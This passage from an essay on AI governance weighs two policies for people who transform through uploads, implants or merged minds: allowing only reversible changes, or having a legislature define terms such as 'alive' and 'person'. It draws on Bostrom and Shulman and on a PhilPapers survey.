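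Another policy is to allow only changes that people can reverse. Ada could have an implant with an off switch, or a scan that left her brain intact if that became possible. She could not merge with another mind or have a scan that destroyed her brain. She would also lose some certainty about her future, because a right to reverse a change is useful only if somebody can exercise it. The changed Ada may never want to go back if the decision is hers alone, but if her brother or a saved copy can decide, they may force her back against her present wishes. Reversing an upload that has lived separately for thirty years would also mean switching off someone with thirty years of her own memories.

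A legislature or another legitimate human body could instead fix what the words mean, as lawmakers did with brain death. It might rule that an upload counts as alive under the AI's instructions but not for inheritance. The reporter would then have a clearer question to answer, and the body could change its ruling later. However, this policy gives up the hope that hard questions can wait until people have finished reflecting, and some people will live under a definition they think is badly wrong. For example, Bostrom and Shulman tentatively hold that a human brain emulation can count as survival, much like waking from a coma, but most of the philosophers who answered PhilPapers' question about uploading leaned toward the view that it is not survival.

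A ruling might also fit transformed people badly. *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* argues that some of Bostrom and Shulman's proposals seem to adapt the language of human rights to new circumstances without accounting for the fact that its basic categories won't survive them. Lawmakers might carefully define "person" and then encounter minds that merge every evening and separate every morning. To revise the definition, they would first have to decide whether those minds get a vote.

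A ban on transformation requires a definition of "transformation", and a rule about reversible changes requires a definition of "reversible". So even a society with either policy would need someone with the authority to settle disputed cases. If people don't give that authority to a human institution, the AI's designers will exercise it when they write the AI's instructions, or the AI will exercise it when it interprets them.
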